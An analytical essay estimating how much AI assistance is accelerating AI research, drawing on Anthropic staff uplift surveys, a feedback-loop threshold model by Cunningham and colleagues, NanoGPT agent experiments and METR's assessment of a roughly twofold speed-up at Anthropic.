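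Code output has risen far more than anyone claims research output has. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies an uplift of more than twofold under every standard economic model he tried, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple version of the reasoning, if coding has a weight of one-third in research and everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or two, times the research. Kwa's proviso is a big one because agents can easily write long-winded code, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him.

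The best-known estimate of how much AI raises researchers' output comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. According to gentic.news, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model. An earlier self-report that wunan discusses on the forum LessWrong had a median of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users, so a few people reported very large gains.

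A fourfold uplift at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 is probably too high an estimate, and roughly twofold seems a better guess. METR's 2025 trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower, and that the developers tended to overestimate how much the tools helped. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker, so the trial is little evidence of how useful AI is now, but there is no reason to think people have become better at judging its usefulness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report for February and concluded that its staff survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's own survey of technical workers in May 2026 produced estimates between 1.4-fold and twofold. Those are self-reports too, and most laboratory staff probably use AI more heavily than the average technical worker.

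### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong AI help must be for progress to accelerate by itself while human labour and training compute stay constant. Better methods make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and extra effort finds better methods. Progress accelerates if each trip round this loop produces a larger percentage gain than the one that started it:

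r × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI derives from Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Comparing models of different sizes, they find that a 2.7-fold rise in training compute (one natural log unit) goes with a score about 6.5 points higher. They assume that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds the same number of points.

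A 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, effort rises by about 0.98 per cent. If r is 1, this eventually raises efficiency by the same 0.98 per cent, which replaces nearly all of the original gain. Progress would therefore accelerate if each point added more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

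Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has added to uplift since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates of uplift at that time were not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If uplift rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent (the natural logarithm of 4, 1.39, divided by 16). A twofold rise gives about 4 per cent. Both are below 15 per cent, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

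That conclusion depends on the estimate of r, and higher estimates of efficiency growth lower the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for several of these growth estimates, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Effort each index point must add | Uplift needed over 16 points if staff output is all of effort | Uplift needed if staff output has a weight of two-thirds |
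|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 19-fold | 84-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold | 40-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 4.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold | 6-fold |

With Epoch AI's tenfold figure, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point. A fourfold uplift, at 9 per cent, now exceeds it, but a twofold uplift, at 4 per cent, still does not.

The flip is doubtful even with a fourfold uplift. Cunningham and colleagues treat staff output as all of research effort, which they acknowledge overstates the effect of AI help. If staff output has a weight of two-thirds, a fourfold uplift adds about 6 per cent a point and again falls short. The calculation also combines the uplift staff reported for Mythos Preview with the 16 points for Opus 4.8. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview was almost five points ahead of Opus 4.7, which puts it nearly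 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over 20 points, a fourfold uplift adds only 7 per cent a point, about level with the lowest bar.

The tenfold estimate also does not fit well with 6.5 points per logarithmic unit. Together they imply that better methods alone would add 15 points a year, but a line through Anthropic's leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose only about 13.6 points a year, and larger training runs must have supplied some of that. If training compute was growing fourfold a year alongside the tenfold gain in methods, each logarithmic unit was worth about 3.7 points, and the bar goes back up to 13 per cent. The two numbers agree only if training compute was hardly growing, which Epoch AI thinks was true in the year to early 2026 but not before.

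However, an average over 16 points hides any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect each point to be worth more as models improve. Acceleration depends on the value of the next point, which could be well above the average.

They also describe a second way to estimate how much a point adds, without asking staff. A 2023 study implies that one more index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI system. The gain to research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is a tenth, a point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to effort. To reach 15 per cent, a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI systems, and all of it at the lower estimate.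 To reach the lowest bar, 7 per cent, the share would have to be between a quarter and a half. No laboratory publishes this share, and the 2023 study is old for this field, but the method suggests that the share is worth watching.

### A hundredfold rise from a small base

Coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is now growing faster than the threefold a year used in this calculation. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure partly because the estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, before coding agents mattered.

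How much faster research effort grew depends on the share of spending that agents reached. A share that grows 100-fold must have started below 1 per cent. Suppose agents went from almost nothing to a tenth of all research spending in six months, while staff and experiment compute kept growing as before. If the agents' work is valued at what it cost, total effort ended up about 11 per cent larger than it would have been without them, and grew at a rate of about 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold. If agents reached half of all spending, effort ended up twice as large as it would have been, and grew at a rate of 12-fold a year.

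If OpenAI took the compute from experiments, the gain was smaller. But a laboratory that expands anything 100-fold in six months presumably thinks it is worth more than it costs, in which case valuing agents at cost understates their contribution.

### What happens when agents keep searching

The calculation above treats an hour of AI work like an hour of human work, adding both to one pool of effort with a single value of r. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption so that they can use the record of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. Experiments with agents suggest that it overstates the value of AI work.

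The clearest evidence comes from NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training a language model. Volunteers compete in a public "speedrun" to train the model to a set standard as fast as possible, so each improvement can be measured. In July 2026 Cunningham and three colleagues at METR published a study of how much people and AI agents improve the speed for each dollar spent. They estimated from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. For agents, they counted the cost of running the AI and of the chips for its experiments.

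An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the cost at which people and agents achieve the same gain. Suppose an agent finds a 2 per cent speed-up for $500 and nothing more however long it runs. If people would need $5,000 for the same gain, the horizon is $5,000. The agent achieves more than people would on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their returns fell much faster than the returns to spending on people, and their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, although the researchers rechecked its intermediate solutions and the speedrun's maintainer judged whether the agents' changes were good enough to accept.

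Cunningham and Manish Shetty had described this pattern in April as an "apple-picking" model of AI research. Agents quickly find the easy improvements, and the returns to further searching then collapse. In terms of the Jones equation, agents behave as though beta were much higher for them than for people. If this is right, running ten times as many copies of the same model will produce far less than ten times the research, and lower running costs will add little to the feedback loop.

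A better model, however, can find improvements that its predecessor couldn't. Anthropic gives its models a timed task of making training code run faster, and according to Gaugr, Claude's speed-up rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in less than a year. This is compatible with there being a limit to what more spending on one model can achieve, because each new model raises that limit.

How much a program can be sped up depends on how inefficient it was at the start, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues note that if code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, its speed can at most double. Highly paid engineers have spent years working on the code behind leading models. People have also searched hard for improvements to the speedrun, so it resembles that code more than a task with 52-fold gains still available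 does.

Other tests of AI research also give mixed results. Companies' system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, show that AI beats people given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems but often fails at complicated debugging. Anthropic has compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research session with those of its own researchers. Gentic.news reports that the best model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Choosing better experiments wastes less compute, so it may eventually matter more than faster code.

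### The pace of progress at Anthropic since October 2025

Uplift, agent hours and optimisation tasks are indirect measures of the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure directly whether progress has sped up. Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models and other internal data, and let them interview staff.

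The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and they attribute most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. After allowing for other uncertainties, they estimate the overall speed-up at about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

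Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was back near the old trend line. Including some internal models had already produced an estimate of about 1.7, and the newest ones raised it to 1.9. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

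If growing compute adds as much progress each year as before, methods must have sped up by more than the 1.9-fold rise in the total pace. For example, if better methods and growing compute each used to supply half of all progress, methods must now be improving 2.8 times as fast. Efficiency that used to triple each year would now be rising about 22-fold a year.

The rise in research effort needed to produce such a jump depends on lambda, the immediate response of progress to effort. With lambda at 1, effort had to rise to 2.8 times its previous trend, and with lambda at 0.4, to 13 times. Alternatively, researchers may have found a new supply of easy ideas. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, a new method that people could have exploited without much AI help.

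In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. The reasons for doubting the fourfold figure apply even more strongly to an informal poll. Taken at face value, though, the doubling gives a rough estimate of how much each of the latest index points added to reported productivity. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models would gain about nine points in four months, so each point added about 8 per cent. That is above the 7 per cent bar but well below the 15 per cent one. With a weight of two-thirds for staff output, the figure is about 5 per cent, below both.

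Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's researchers saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. This directly challenges the objection that experiments need compute, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's researchers say much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

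Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised an analysis by the company in the following weeks. The size of the speedup matters because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but says those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

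A doubled pace is faster than most forecasters expected. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) gave it 8 per cent. The 1.9 figure is below 3 and covers only Anthropic, but the upper end of METR's range is close to 3, three years before 2029.

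This speedup still isn't self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition continues with no growth in staff or chips. It also doesn't show that ideas have stopped getting harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each comparable advance takes more total work, if enough extra work becomes available. Agents supply that extra work. When r is 1, efficiency can keep rising 22-fold a year only while research effort also rises 22-fold a year. If the growth of agent work slowed and effort went back to tripling each year, efficiency growth would return to its old pace.

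### Acceleration in narrow abilities only

METR's estimate and the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues both come from benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a feedback loop could speed up progress in some abilities but not others.

In this part of their model, AI has two kinds of capability. Narrow capability helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability makes AI useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so broad capability does not appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in efficiency. For broad capability to accelerate too, each gain in efficiency must keep adding enough to it. Suppose every doubling of efficiency takes 10 per cent less time than the last but adds 20 per cent less to broad capability. After five doublings, efficiency improves 1.7 times as fast as at the start, but broad capability improves at little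 more than half its original rate.

Cunningham and colleagues consider this a plausible near-term outcome, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Progress would be fastest where a program can easily check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics, and slower in work that depends on judgement or on data that is hard to collect. They accept that narrow gains might help in other areas. An AI system built only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

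The same imbalance can arise inside AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. When the second becomes ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. However efficient the second becomes, the total can't fall below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and speeds up for a while, then slows as the process that AI can't improve takes up nearly all the compute.

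They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as making a finished model run faster or getting better answers from it. They expect it to help least in designing new network architectures, where a fair test may need a large training run. The Transformer, one such architecture, accounts for most of the historical gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.
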